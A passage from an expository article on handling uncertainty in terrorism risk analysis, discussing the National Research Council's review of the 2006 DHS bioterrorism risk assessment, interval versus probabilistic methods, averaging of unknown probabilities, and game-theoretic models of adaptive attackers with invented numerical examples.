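where the integral runs from *u* = *z* to *u* = 1. At *z* = 0.5, the result is 0.85. Starting from no knowledge of either step, the analysts have become 85% sure that the attack would fail more often than it succeeds. Additional steps make them surer still.

| Number of unknown steps | Mean chance of success | Probability that the chance exceeds 50% | Interval answer |
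|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 0 to 1 |

An analyst could thus make an attack look less likely to succeed by dividing it into more steps about which nobody knows anything. This results from assuming that the chances of success at each step are independent and uniformly distributed, because their product is then high only if every chance happens to be high at once. If the two chances were always equal, for instance because both depended on the attacker's skill, the probability that their product exceeds 50% would be 29% instead of 15%, although each chance would still have a uniform distribution.

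Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, put a similar problem to an email list of risk analysts. He told them that one factor lay between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.3 and 0.5, and asked what they could conclude about the product. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the end points and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually with uniform distributions, which concentrates the probability in the middle of that range. Ferson objected that nothing in the problem justified this, since the true product could be 0.06 or 0.2 every time.

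Intervals can also be combined with ordinary probabilities. In another of Ferson's problems, the first factor lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the second varies randomly around a median of 5 with a known distribution. The product is below 1 when the second factor is below 1 divided by the first. If the first factor is 0.2, the second must be below 5, which happens half the time. If the first factor is 0.3, the second must be below 3.33, which happens about 2% of the time. The available information therefore shows only that the product is below 1 between about 2% and 50% of the time, whereas a simulation with a uniform distribution for the first factor gives a single figure of about 15%.

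Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) call this mixture of intervals and probabilities probability-bound analysis. The pair of outer curves it produces is called a probability box. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) also surveys ways to build a related tool, the Dempster-Shafer structure, from data and expert opinion. This structure attaches weights to whole intervals instead of single values. Suppose an analyst gives 60% of the weight to an expert who puts the chance of escaping detection between 10% and 30%, and 40% to an expert who puts it between 20% and 70%. The "belief" that the chance is at most 30% is 0.6, because only the first range lies entirely at or below 30%. The "plausibility" is 1, because both ranges include values below 30%. The analyst reports both numbers instead of choosing a probability between them.

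### Whether ignorance needs a probability

In Appendix G of the committee's review, Singpurwalla gave the opposing view, which he attributed to the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley, that probability is "the only satisfactory way" to quantify uncertainty. If a probability expresses the odds at which a person would bet, then someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A person whose probabilities follow the rules is called coherent.

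The argument also affects decisions. Singpurwalla defined risk as the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility (a numerical value for how good or bad it is), and the best action as the one with the least risk. Without probabilities, an analyst can't calculate these sums to compare actions. Suppose that a defence is worth its price only if the chance of a harmful attack exceeds 10%. If the chance of escaping detection in the attack tree lies between 10% and 70%, and the other branches have their original values, the chance of a harmful attack lies between 2.5% and 17.5%. An official with only that interval can't tell whether the defence is worth buying. A distribution would give a mean, and so a decision, though Ferson would say that the decision came from a shape the analyst made up.

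Part of the appendix's criticism does not apply to intervals. Singpurwalla most strongly criticized possibility theory, an alternative to probability that grew out of fuzzy sets. He wrote that its rules had never been justified and did not prescribe how to calculate risk. Fuzzy sets deal with vague statements such as "few leakages", and Flage and colleagues left them out of their survey because vagueness is a different problem from ignorance of a definite quantity. Singpurwalla was less critical of upper and lower probabilities, which are much closer to what Ferson proposed. He cited a method for making decisions with them and said it lacked "the force of coherence" but might serve as a basis for risk analysis. He also thought unproven tools of this kind were worth trying, given the repeated calls for alternatives to probability.

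Ferson's arguments assume that risk analysis should treat probabilities as frequencies, an interpretation he acknowledged most probability theorists had abandoned. He defended it for public health and environmental protection, where he thought regulators should not mix an analyst's beliefs with the evidence because the result would be a "formal calculation of suspicions". Singpurwalla conceded that many people object to subjective probabilities in public policy, and recommended using frequency methods as a check wherever hard data exist.

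Deliberate attacks rarely provide such data, which weakens the stricter position more than the argument about coherence does. In *Uncertainty*, a talk to the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, Ferson (2014) called ignorance "incertitude" and kept it separate from variability. But an expert who says that an attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 70% is expressing a belief, as is an expert who draws a curve. The bound is a weaker claim and easier to defend, but no long run of attacks supports it. If the experts refuse to claim anything they cannot support, the bounds on many steps will be 0 and 1, and so will the bounds on the result.

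The interval calculation is therefore more useful as a test of the distributions than as a replacement for them. An analyst who runs the tree with distributions and again with bounds can see how much of the conclusion depends on the shapes the experts chose. In the example with five unknown steps, the comparison would show that the 0.08% is a product of the method.

### Whether the division depends on the model

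Everything so far assumes that analysts can say which uncertainties are randomness and which are ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defined an uncertainty as epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory (randomness) if not. Two competent modellers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently.

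Detection in the attack tree can change category in this way. In a simple model, a prepared attacker has a 40% chance of escaping, and the analyst treats the outcome as chance. A colleague refines the model by asking whether the defenders' only sensor covers the attacker's route. If it does, the attacker escapes 10% of the time, and if it does not, 85% of the time. The sensor is already in place, but neither analyst knows where. They agree that there is a 60% probability that it covers the route.

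| Model | Chance of escaping detection | Harm above 500 casualties | Harm above 5,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: detection is chance | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Refined: sensor covers the route (60% probability) | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Refined: sensor does not cover the route (40% probability) | 85% | 21.3% | 8.5% |
| Refined, averaged | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The average is the same in both models, and nobody has learned anything new about the sensor. But the simple model has one risk curve, while the refined model has two that are far apart. The 90th percentile for the chance of harm is 10% in the simple model and 21.3% in the refined one. A government that has promised to act whenever that percentile exceeds 15% would therefore act only if it used the refined model. If the analysts then discover that the defenders move the sensor at random every day, its position counts as randomness again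 until someone finds out how the defenders pick the routes.

The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* is a chapter by a panel that reviewed guidance for calculating earthquake hazards, in which a group of specialists had urged analysts to separate randomness from ignorance throughout. The panel compared two models of a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over an area, and the other contains an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions and stresses. Since little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but the model with faults has far more uncertainty due to ignorance. The panel concluded that the division is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ignorance, and that decisions based on percentile curves, including the median, depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of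 model. It also noted that a rational person would accept the same bet on a coin before the toss as after it, if the result is still hidden.

The boundary between randomness and ignorance also moves as a science develops. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates how variability in estimates of ground shaking becomes epistemic uncertainty as prediction procedures grow more sophisticated. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which both kinds of uncertainty are present in one quantity. Wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-run behaviour from limited records, so their knowledge of the randomness is incomplete.

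Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accepted that the division between randomness and ignorance depends on the model, but still recommended it because, within a given model, it identifies the uncertainties that analysts could reduce. They thought it more important that the division can reveal dependence between events. Ignorance about a shared parameter makes otherwise separate events depend on each other, which analysts may overlook if they label that ignorance as randomness. For example, if several attackers can use the same unmonitored route, their chances of escaping rise and fall together.

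The earthquake panel also found a narrower use for separation. It thought a full epistemic analysis was most useful while experts are comparing evidence and weighing rival models. It considered limited tests of how the result changes with each input sufficient for deciding where more research would help. For final decisions, it relied on work by Daniele Veneziano, which implies that the average hazard is enough if the estimate will stay about the same for the lifetime of the project. If the estimate may change, the decision should allow for possible changes, which can be expensive. For example, owners may have to strengthen a building if a new study raises the hazard above the legal limit, but they gain much less if the study lowers it. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the part that new evidence could resolve during the project, which may be much smaller than the total ignorance in the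 model.

In the attack tree example, the refined model is the better of the two if an official can find out where the sensor is before buying more defences, because it shows that learning the location would move the estimate from 10% to either 2.5% or 21.3%. If nobody will find out in time, separating the two curves adds little to a decision about a single attack. An assessment that separates randomness from ignorance should therefore also state which unknowns someone could realistically resolve, and by when.

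## The view that only the averaged probability matters

There is much less reason to separate ignorance from randomness if nobody will resolve any of the unknowns before a decision. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have long argued that a single probability is enough in that case. The committee that reviewed the 2006 assessment agreed, offered a proof, and advised DHS to stop asking experts for distributions over branch probabilities.

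### One number for one choice

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, treated a probability as a description of what someone knows about an event. On this account, a person who is unsure of a probability is unsure of the number they would assign to the event if they knew it, which in case B is either 0.1% or 19.9%. Howard argued that, for a single occurrence and without further information, logical consistency requires the person to assign the mean of the possible values. If they consider the two values equally likely, the mean is 10%, and assigning 15% to the attempt would be inconsistent.

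The same average is enough for choosing between actions. Suppose an official can buy a defence that halves the casualties from any attack, at a price they consider as bad as 100 casualties. In both cases the attack tree gives 460 expected casualties. The defence prevents 230 of them in case A. In case B it prevents either 2.3 or 457.7, which again averages 230, so the official should buy it in both cases. In case B there is an even chance that the money is wasted, but the official cannot act on this without knowing which value is true.

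In general, if θ stands for the unknown parameters, the expected utility of an action for one value of θ is

Σ P(outcome | θ) × U(outcome).

The utility U of an outcome does not depend on θ, since 1,000 deaths are equally bad whatever the attacker's chances were. Averaging over θ therefore weights each outcome's utility by its averaged probability.

Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty differ at a basic level, where "uncertainty is uncertainty". He granted that in practice the distinction draws attention to problems such as how to structure a model, how to assess its probabilities and what information to gather, but he preferred to address those problems directly.

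### The committee's proof

The National Research Council committee applied this reasoning to the distribution of harm. Suppose that an incident must follow one of several scenarios, where ξᵢ is the probability of scenario *i* and fᵢ(x) is the distribution of harm *x* if that scenario happens. The experts do not know the scenario probabilities, and the joint distribution π(ξ) describes their ignorance about them.

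If the experts did know the scenario probabilities, the distribution of harm would be a weighted average over the scenarios:

f(x | ξ) = Σ ξᵢ fᵢ(x).

Since they do not, they average this over every possible set of scenario probabilities, weighting each set by how plausible it is:

f(x) = ∫ f(x | ξ) π(ξ) dξ.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

f(x) = ∫ Σ ξᵢ fᵢ(x) π(ξ) dξ.

The harm distributions fᵢ(x) do not depend on ξ, and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so

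f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) ∫ ξᵢ π(ξ) dξ.

The integral that remains is the definition of the mean of ξᵢ. Therefore

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) E(ξᵢ).

Only the means are left. The committee pointed out that this holds even if the scenario probabilities depend heavily on one another.

An invented example illustrates the result. The probability that an attack escapes detection is either 20% or 60%, and the two values are equally likely. An undetected attack does no harm half the time, causes 1,000 casualties 30% of the time and causes 10,000 casualties 20% of the time. A detected attack still causes 1,000 casualties 10% of the time, because detection sometimes comes too late.

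| Chance of escaping detection | No harm | 1,000 casualties | 10,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Average of the two rows above | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 40%, calculated directly | 74% | 18% | 8% |

The last two rows would also match if the experts had spread their belief evenly from 0% to 80%, or from 39% to 41%. Every statistic of the averaged distribution, including its percentiles and the 8% chance of the worst outcome, depends only on the 40% average.

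Moving fᵢ(x) outside the integral assumes either that the harm distributions are certain or that uncertainty about them is unrelated to uncertainty about the scenario probabilities. The 2006 calculation met this condition because it left out uncertainty about the consequence models. The version planned for 2008 would include that uncertainty, so it might not meet the condition. For example, if an attacker's skill is unknown, and greater skill raises both the chance of escaping detection and the resulting harm, the proof no longer applies as written.

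### From scenarios to branches

The experts had supplied branch probabilities, which the computer multiplied along each path to get scenario probabilities. The committee's recommendation therefore depends on analysts being able to replace each branch probability with its mean before multiplying, which is a stronger result than the committee proved.

For two branch probabilities *u* and *v* on the same path, the mean of the product is

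E(uv) = E(u) E(v) + Cov(u, v).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two unknowns tend to be high together or low together. If they are independent, it is zero and the product of the means is correct. Washburn wrote in his review that the means of the branch probabilities are enough as long as the branch probabilities at different steps are independent, and he noted that they were in the 2006 work.

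Washburn later added a note because this point had caused confusion. The *events* in a tree usually depend on one another, which is not a problem. For example, an attacker may have a 40% chance of escaping detection on one route and a 70% chance on another, so escape depends on the earlier choice of route. A problem arises only if the unknown *probabilities* are linked, so that learning that the 40% should have been 60% would also be a reason to raise the 70%.

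The committee included a worked example with its report. Wilson and Pollock, in *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities*, built a tree with two steps, two outcomes at each, and a harm distribution at the end of each of the four paths. The uncertain branch probabilities had means of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The authors calculated the distribution of harm in four ways:

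- a simulation that drew a million attacks, with new branch probabilities for each
- the 2006 method, with 500 sets of branch probabilities
- a shorter simulation that used only the branch means
- an exact formula that used only the branch means

The four results agreed closely. But the code draws the branch probabilities independently, so the example meets Washburn's condition and cannot show what happens when the condition fails. Even strong dependence would have made little difference to this tree. The first path has a mean probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and no dependence between the two branch probabilities could raise it above 0.44.

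Dependence between unknowns can matter more when the experts know less. Suppose an attacker must pass two steps, and the chance of passing each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The attacker passes both with probability 25% if the unknowns are independent, but 34% if a shared unknown, such as skill, makes both chances low or both high.

The recommendation still works if analysts ask the experts for the probability that an attacker passes the second step *given that they have passed the first*, and use it on the second branch. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, so in the example with shared skill this probability is 0.34 / 0.5 = 68%, and 0.5 × 0.68 gives the correct 34%. Single probabilities are always enough for one incident, provided the experts allow for what each earlier step would reveal about the attacker. That is hard to do mentally. An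 expert who considers each step separately will answer 50%, and DHS had already found that its experts struggled with conditional questions.

The committee's chapter moves from scenario probabilities to branch probabilities without stating Washburn's condition. The omission did not affect its account of the 2006 model, because the computer drew the probabilities at different steps separately. But it left DHS without a warning for later models, in which the unknowns might be linked.

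### Whether DHS should have dropped the distributions

The committee called the distributions over branch probabilities unnecessary and said that they increased computing time and made the results harder to explain and understand. Washburn's main suggestion for future work was also to remove them. He wrote that experts would be uncomfortable naming a definite probability but were probably just as uncomfortable naming the two parameters of a beta distribution. He added that most textbooks on decision theory did not discuss epistemic uncertainty, and that DHS could use standard software if it left epistemic uncertainty out.

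The argument about computing time was weak. DHS replied that the event tree took only minutes to solve and that the consequence models took most of the computing time. Wilson and Pollock's shorter simulation would still have needed samples from every consequence distribution, so it would still have required most of that computation.

The argument about complexity was better. At a step with three outcomes, giving each outcome its own beta distribution takes six numbers, while single probabilities take two, because the third follows from the others. The 2006 model had more than 3,000 beta distributions, and the long dispute over how the computer sampled them is evidence that they made the work hard to follow.

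However, asking for single probabilities saves effort only if the experts answer with the mean. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that a step succeeds 1% of the time but think there is a 10% chance that it succeeds half the time. The mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If asked for one number, this expert may well say 1%, the value they think most likely, and the model will then understate the risk by a factor of almost six. An analyst could catch this mistake by asking about the range during the interview. Passing only the mean on to the model would then give the committee the simpler calculation it wants.

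DHS objected most strongly that the results would no longer show uncertainty. In an attachment to its reply, DHS accepted that the mathematics in the worked example was correct but wrote that using only the means would "grossly overstate our confidence in risk results". DHS said that the experts' distributions were typically wide and that it had an obligation to report this to decision makers, which was why it feared that leaders would take a ranking from 1 to 28 as sound if it showed no uncertainty. DHS also found the recommendation hard to reconcile with other chapters of the committee's report, which called on analysts to address uncertainty and communicate it clearly.

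Part of this objection is a misunderstanding. An averaged probability already includes epistemic uncertainty, though DHS described the proposal as ignoring all of it. The 10% in case B fully accounts for the chance that the true figure is 19.9%. A risk curve calculated from the means would also show decision makers how widely the number of deaths might vary, which the bars on the 2006 charts did not.

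DHS was right, though, that nobody can judge how reliable a ranking is from averages alone. Suppose that agent X causes either 100 or 1,100 expected deaths, with equal probability, while agent Y is known to cause 500. X has the higher mean, 600, so it ranks first, but there is a 50% chance that it is far less dangerous than Y. A list that only places X above Y doesn't show this. DHS had other evidence that the order was uncertain, because a simpler scoring method that it ran alongside the event tree confirmed only 75% to 80% of the priorities. It offered no evidence about how leaders would have read a list without uncertainties, but its concern was reasonable.

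The committee conceded that its simplification would remove the family of risk curves, but it saw no use for anything except their average, either in the 2006 work or in any improvement it recommended. DHS pointed to the curves at the start of its results chapter. The bars, which come from the same 500 trees, had also helped it sort the agents into tiers, and it could not have done that with averages alone. The committee's claim is true only for choices that depend on the average, such as which of two defences to buy today.

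The committee's own chapter also describes a purpose for which the average is not enough. The 2006 assessment identified three areas in which better knowledge would most reduce uncertainty: the preferences of terrorist groups, the detection of an attack and the response to it, and the properties of the agents. An official choosing which research to fund needs to know which parameters are poorly understood and whether learning their values could change a decision. The official cannot learn this from averages, although an analyst could learn part of it by changing one probability at a time and recalculating, as DHS also did.

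### Where the argument's premises fail

The expected-utility argument concerns one choice about one incident, but the sixteenth stage of the 2006 event tree allowed a group that had succeeded once to keep attacking until the authorities stopped it. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ). The committee derived this formula after finding that the one DHS used was wrong, and DHS accepted the correction.

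For agents produced inside the United States, DHS put the mean of λ at 0.64, which gives 2.8 attacks. But suppose λ is either 0.4 or 0.88, with equal probability. The expected number of attacks is then either 1.7 or 8.3, which averages to 5, so using the mean of λ would understate the number by almost half. Washburn's argument requires that no probability enter the calculation of a scenario more than once, but λ enters again with every further attack. The mistake would not have shown in the 2006 charts, because dividing by total risk cancels any factor that all the agents share.

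Repetition also gives officials new information and a chance to choose again. Howard observed that anyone who is not completely sure that a coin is fair must raise the probability of heads after seeing a head. He showed with a numerical example that one nuclear plant's failure can considerably raise the probability that analysts must assign to a second failure in the same group. In case B, one successful attack would raise the estimate for the next from 10% to 19.8%, while in case A it would stay at 10%. So two officials who start with the same averaged probability, one in each case, should respond differently to the same attack. The committee expected that any detected attack would change every probability in the tree.

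The argument also assumes that the utilities cover everything the decision maker cares about. In his appendix, Singpurwalla warned that risk assessments often use deaths or dollars in place of utilities, and that these may not reflect what people prefer. Someone who thinks 5,000 deaths at once are more than five times as bad as 1,000 can still work from the averaged distribution of harm, but not from the expected number of deaths.

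A more serious problem arises if the decision maker cares about the unknown parameter itself. Suppose a government must close a facility if an inquiry finds that the true chance of a harmful attack exceeds 15%, and that closing it would be as bad as 200 casualties. In case A, the inquiry will find 10% and the facility stays open. In case B, there is an even chance that the inquiry will find 19.9% and the facility must close, which adds an expected loss equal to 100 casualties. An analysis that lists only attacks and casualties would treat the two cases as equal. Adding closure to the outcomes solves the problem, but its 50% probability comes from the distribution over the parameter and can't be recovered from the averaged probability of an attack.

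Some people dislike unknown probabilities even when the bets are otherwise the same. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) discusses two urns, one with a known proportion of white balls and one with an unknown proportion. It quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases but that the argument for this has more weight when the urn is known. Economists associate the example with Daniel Ellsberg, who published on it in 1961. Someone might prefer to bet on the known urn both when white wins and when black wins. No single probability of drawing white from the unknown urn fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below 1/2 and the second that it is above 1/2.

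Defenders of expected utility regard this pattern as a mistake, and they can argue that incoherent probabilities lead to sure losses. But that argument assumes that a person with a given probability will take either side of a bet at the same price. Someone who bets on the unknown urn only at favourable odds, and otherwise refuses both sides, avoids the sure loss. Public officials are often in a similar position, and the argument gives them no reason to be indifferent between cases A and B unless they already accept that single numbers should guide their choices.

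The most important premise for the bioterrorism assessment is that nobody can wait and learn more before acting. Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) made this premise explicit in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* They argued that uncertainty about probabilities is not worth describing when people must take final action on the information available now, and that describing it often does not improve decisions. The National Research Council's *Reprinted Interim Report* lists all three as members of the committee, yet the committee did not state this condition in its proof or recommendation.

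Agents X and Y show what the condition excludes. Suppose there is money for one defence programme, which would prevent half of the deaths from the agent it targets. An official who must choose today should pick X, which saves 300 lives on average, compared with 250 for Y. If a study could establish whether X causes 100 or 1,100 expected deaths, the official would pick Y in the first case and save 250 lives, and pick X in the second and save 550. The average is 400, so the study is worth 100 lives, less its cost and any harm that occurs during the delay. If X were already certain to cause 600 deaths, the study would be worth nothing.

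The committee's advice was therefore sound for a purchase that could not wait. But the White House had asked for updates at least every two years, and officials could commission research between updates, so many of the decisions the assessment was meant to inform were not final.

US nuclear regulators use averages but also keep the distributions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean estimates of risk with the safety goals it adopted in 1986, which limit the risk that a reactor may add for people living near it. Its *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on plant risk assessment, still covers how to express ignorance about parameters as subjective probabilities and carry it through to the results for a whole system.

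Analysts who report the mean still need the spread, as a hypothetical plant shows. Its engineers are 90% sure that a certain accident happens once in 100,000 years, but they see a 10% chance that it happens once in 1,000 years. The mean frequency is about once in 9,200 years, so the plant fails a limit of once in 10,000 years, mostly because of the less likely rate. If tests rule that rate out, the plant meets the limit without any change to its equipment. A regulator who saw only the mean could not tell whether to order tests or new equipment.

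## The view that an adversary's choices should not be treated as random

The case for averaging assumes that the unknown probabilities do not depend on what the official decides. The probability that an attacker chooses a particular target may depend on it, because the attacker can look at the defences first. The committee that reviewed the 2006 assessment therefore objected to how DHS had used the event tree, with experts supplying probabilities for the attacker's decisions just as they had for technical failures. In its summary, the National Research Council wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

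In a later chapter of its review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council committee argued that terrorists, unlike reactor failures and storms, can move to a less protected city, or switch from hijacking planes to bombing them if security makes hijacking harder. It cited *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not*, by Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, which compares how to divide a budget against chance events and against terrorists.

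### Two routes

A hypothetical attacker can take either of two routes. A successful attack does 100 units of harm on route A and 80 on route B, and an attack on either route succeeds half the time, so the expected harm is 50 on A and 40 on B. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the attacker will take A, so the overall expected harm is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47.

Now suppose a defence halves the chance of success on A. If the choice probabilities stay at 70% and 30%, expected harm falls from 47 to 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 40 = 29.5, so an analyst who keeps them fixed values the defence at 17.5 units. But an attacker who always takes the more harmful route would switch from A, where expected harm was 50, to B, where it is 40. Against this attacker, the defence reduces expected harm by 10 units.

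Assigning fixed probabilities to an adversary's choices can also lead the analyst to buy the wrong defence. Suppose the same money could either halve an attack's chance of success on one of two routes, or cut the chances on both by smaller fractions that add up to a half.

| Defence | Expected harm on A | Expected harm on B | Choice fixed at 70% and 30% | Attacker takes the more harmful route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
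| None | 50 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Halve the chance on A | 25 | 40 | 29.5 | 40 |
| Halve the chance on B | 50 | 20 | 41 | 50 |
| Cut both by a quarter | 37.5 | 30 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Cut A by a third and B by a sixth | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The analyst with fixed probabilities would spend everything on A. Against an attacker who adapts, both divided defences result in less expected harm than this. With the best one, the expected harm is 33.3 whichever route the attacker takes, so the official no longer needs to predict the choice.

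Five members of the committee presented the objection to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They asked how the DHS method would have rated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the use of planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have given a very small number, making the risk look insignificant.

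This argument is weaker than the committee's main one. Giving a small probability to one plan among thousands is not a mistake, since the probabilities of all the plans can still add up to a large risk. The mistake is to spread probability over many plans when the attacker will pick the worst one. Suppose ten plans always succeed, and one kills 1,000 people while the others kill 10 each. If the attacker is equally likely to choose any of them, the expected number of deaths is 109, but an attacker who compares the plans and chooses the deadliest will kill 1,000.

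### What the attacker may know

Gerald Brown, who co-wrote the 2008 commentary, and Tony Cox, another member of the committee, later made a broader case against expert probabilities for an attacker's choices. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox 2011) begins with attackers who have read the assessment. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the ranking may avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem too hard, and carry out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true. The 2006 results were secret, which limits this problem, but attackers can still observe some of the defences a government buys because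 of a secret ranking.

Their next example works even if the assessment never leaks. An attacker can afford one of two plans, A or B, and cares only about success. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget on defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget between the two, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

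A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender concentrates on B. But the attacker may be able to do some research before choosing. If the research shows that B would fail, which has a 40% probability, the attacker turns to A. Brown and Cox worked out the attacker's choices for several kinds of research, and the expected deaths can be calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Chance of attacking with A | Chance of attacking with B | Expected deaths, all defence on B | Expected deaths, defence split |
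|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both plans would succeed, and does nothing if neither would.)

Concentrating on B is right only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn faces several possible pairs of choice probabilities, which Brown and Cox call an uncertainty set. They recommend robust optimization, choosing the defence whose worst result over the set is least bad. Here that is the split defence, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for concentrating on B.

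One of their conclusions from this example does not hold. They wrote that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because only then might there be no attack. Compared with researching neither plan, researching both lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but it raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 60% to 100%. The overall chance of a successful attack therefore rises from 60% to 72%.

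Good records do not solve the problem, because past results reflect past choices. Brown and Cox illustrated this with invented data on two types of attack. The defender sees only the last row of the table, while the attackers know which of their members are elite and which are ordinary.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
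| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with type B, but the defender concludes that type A is the weak point. Type A looks easier because the elite attackers nearly always used it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

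Brown and Cox used these examples to criticize a formula, widely used at DHS and elsewhere, that defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They repeat two criticisms that Cox made in 2008, that the formula ignores dependence among the three factors and that it does not help officials allocate protective spending well. The first is the covariance problem from the previous section, here caused by the attacker. Suppose one of two sites will be attacked, and an attack would succeed 80% of the time at the first and 20% at the second. An analyst who averages the two gets 50%, but an attacker who knows the sites will choose the first and succeed 80% of the time.

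The timing of an attack has the same effect. If the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, an attack on a random day succeeds half the time. An attacker who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. The "probability that an attack succeeds" therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula.

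### Which kind of uncertainty a choice is

An attacker's choice can be uncertain for several reasons, some of which count as randomness and others as ignorance.

The defender may not know what the attacker wants. Some groups may want as many deaths as possible, while others want publicity or revenge on a particular target. This uncertainty is epistemic, since the attacker's aims are already settled and intelligence could reveal them. A figure such as 70% can express it. In the two-route example, the experts may be 70% sure that the attacker wants the most harm and 30% sure that the attacker has a private reason to use B. If the defender protects A, the first kind of attacker moves to B and the second still uses B, so expected harm falls from 47 to 40, not 29.5.

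The attacker may also be mistaken or unsure about what will work, so the defender needs to know what the attacker believes, even if the belief is false. Evidence could reduce the defender's uncertainty about these beliefs, but they may change before the attack. In Brown and Cox's example, whether plan B would succeed can be a matter of chance to the defender but a known fact to an attacker who has done the research. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the model. Here it also depends on which side is doing the modelling.

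Finally, an attacker may randomize on purpose, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender can guard only one of the two routes, guarding a route halves the attacker's chance of success on it, and neither side sees the other's decision in advance. An attacker who always took A would find A guarded and do 25 units of harm. An attacker who takes A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9 does 33.3 units on average whichever route the defender guards, and no other mixture guarantees as much. The defender does best by guarding A two-thirds of the time.

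This last uncertainty is randomness in the full sense, because it would remain even if the defender knew the attacker's aims, beliefs and exact odds. But those odds are still the result of an analysis. If guards on A could cut the chance of success there to 10% instead of 25%, the attacker would choose A only a third of the time. The committee's demand that choice probabilities be outputs of the analysis therefore doesn't depend on the claim that attackers never act at random.

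In a nested simulation, an adversary's unknown aims and beliefs belong in the outer loop, and deliberate randomizing belongs in the inner loop. When an expert gives only a single probability for a branch of the tree, the analyst cannot tell which kind of uncertainty the expert had in mind.

### The committee's three models

The committee proposed three ways to calculate an attacker's choices. The simplest, the Bioterrorist Decision Model, converts the 2006 event tree into a decision tree. Analysts replace each random event that represents an attacker's decision with a decision node. They give each remaining random event a single probability instead of a distribution, and remove the stages for how often groups attack and whether they attack again. A computer then works backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging the damage at each random event and assuming the attacker takes the option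 with the highest expected damage at each decision.

The model is built from the attacker's point of view, so US actions appear in it as random events. To test a defence, analysts change the affected probabilities and run the model again. The National Research Council committee stressed that this could be done quickly with commercial software and that much of DHS's existing work would carry over. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) later presented a bioterrorism model based on the same contrast between hazards and adversaries, who observe vulnerabilities and adapt.

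Brown and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, Matthew Carlyle and Kevin Wood, supplied a three-level model, adapted from work for the US military. The defender first chooses a set of investments *d*, which are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*. The defender then limits the damage with a response *m*, using whatever the earlier investments have made available. The best investments are those that achieve

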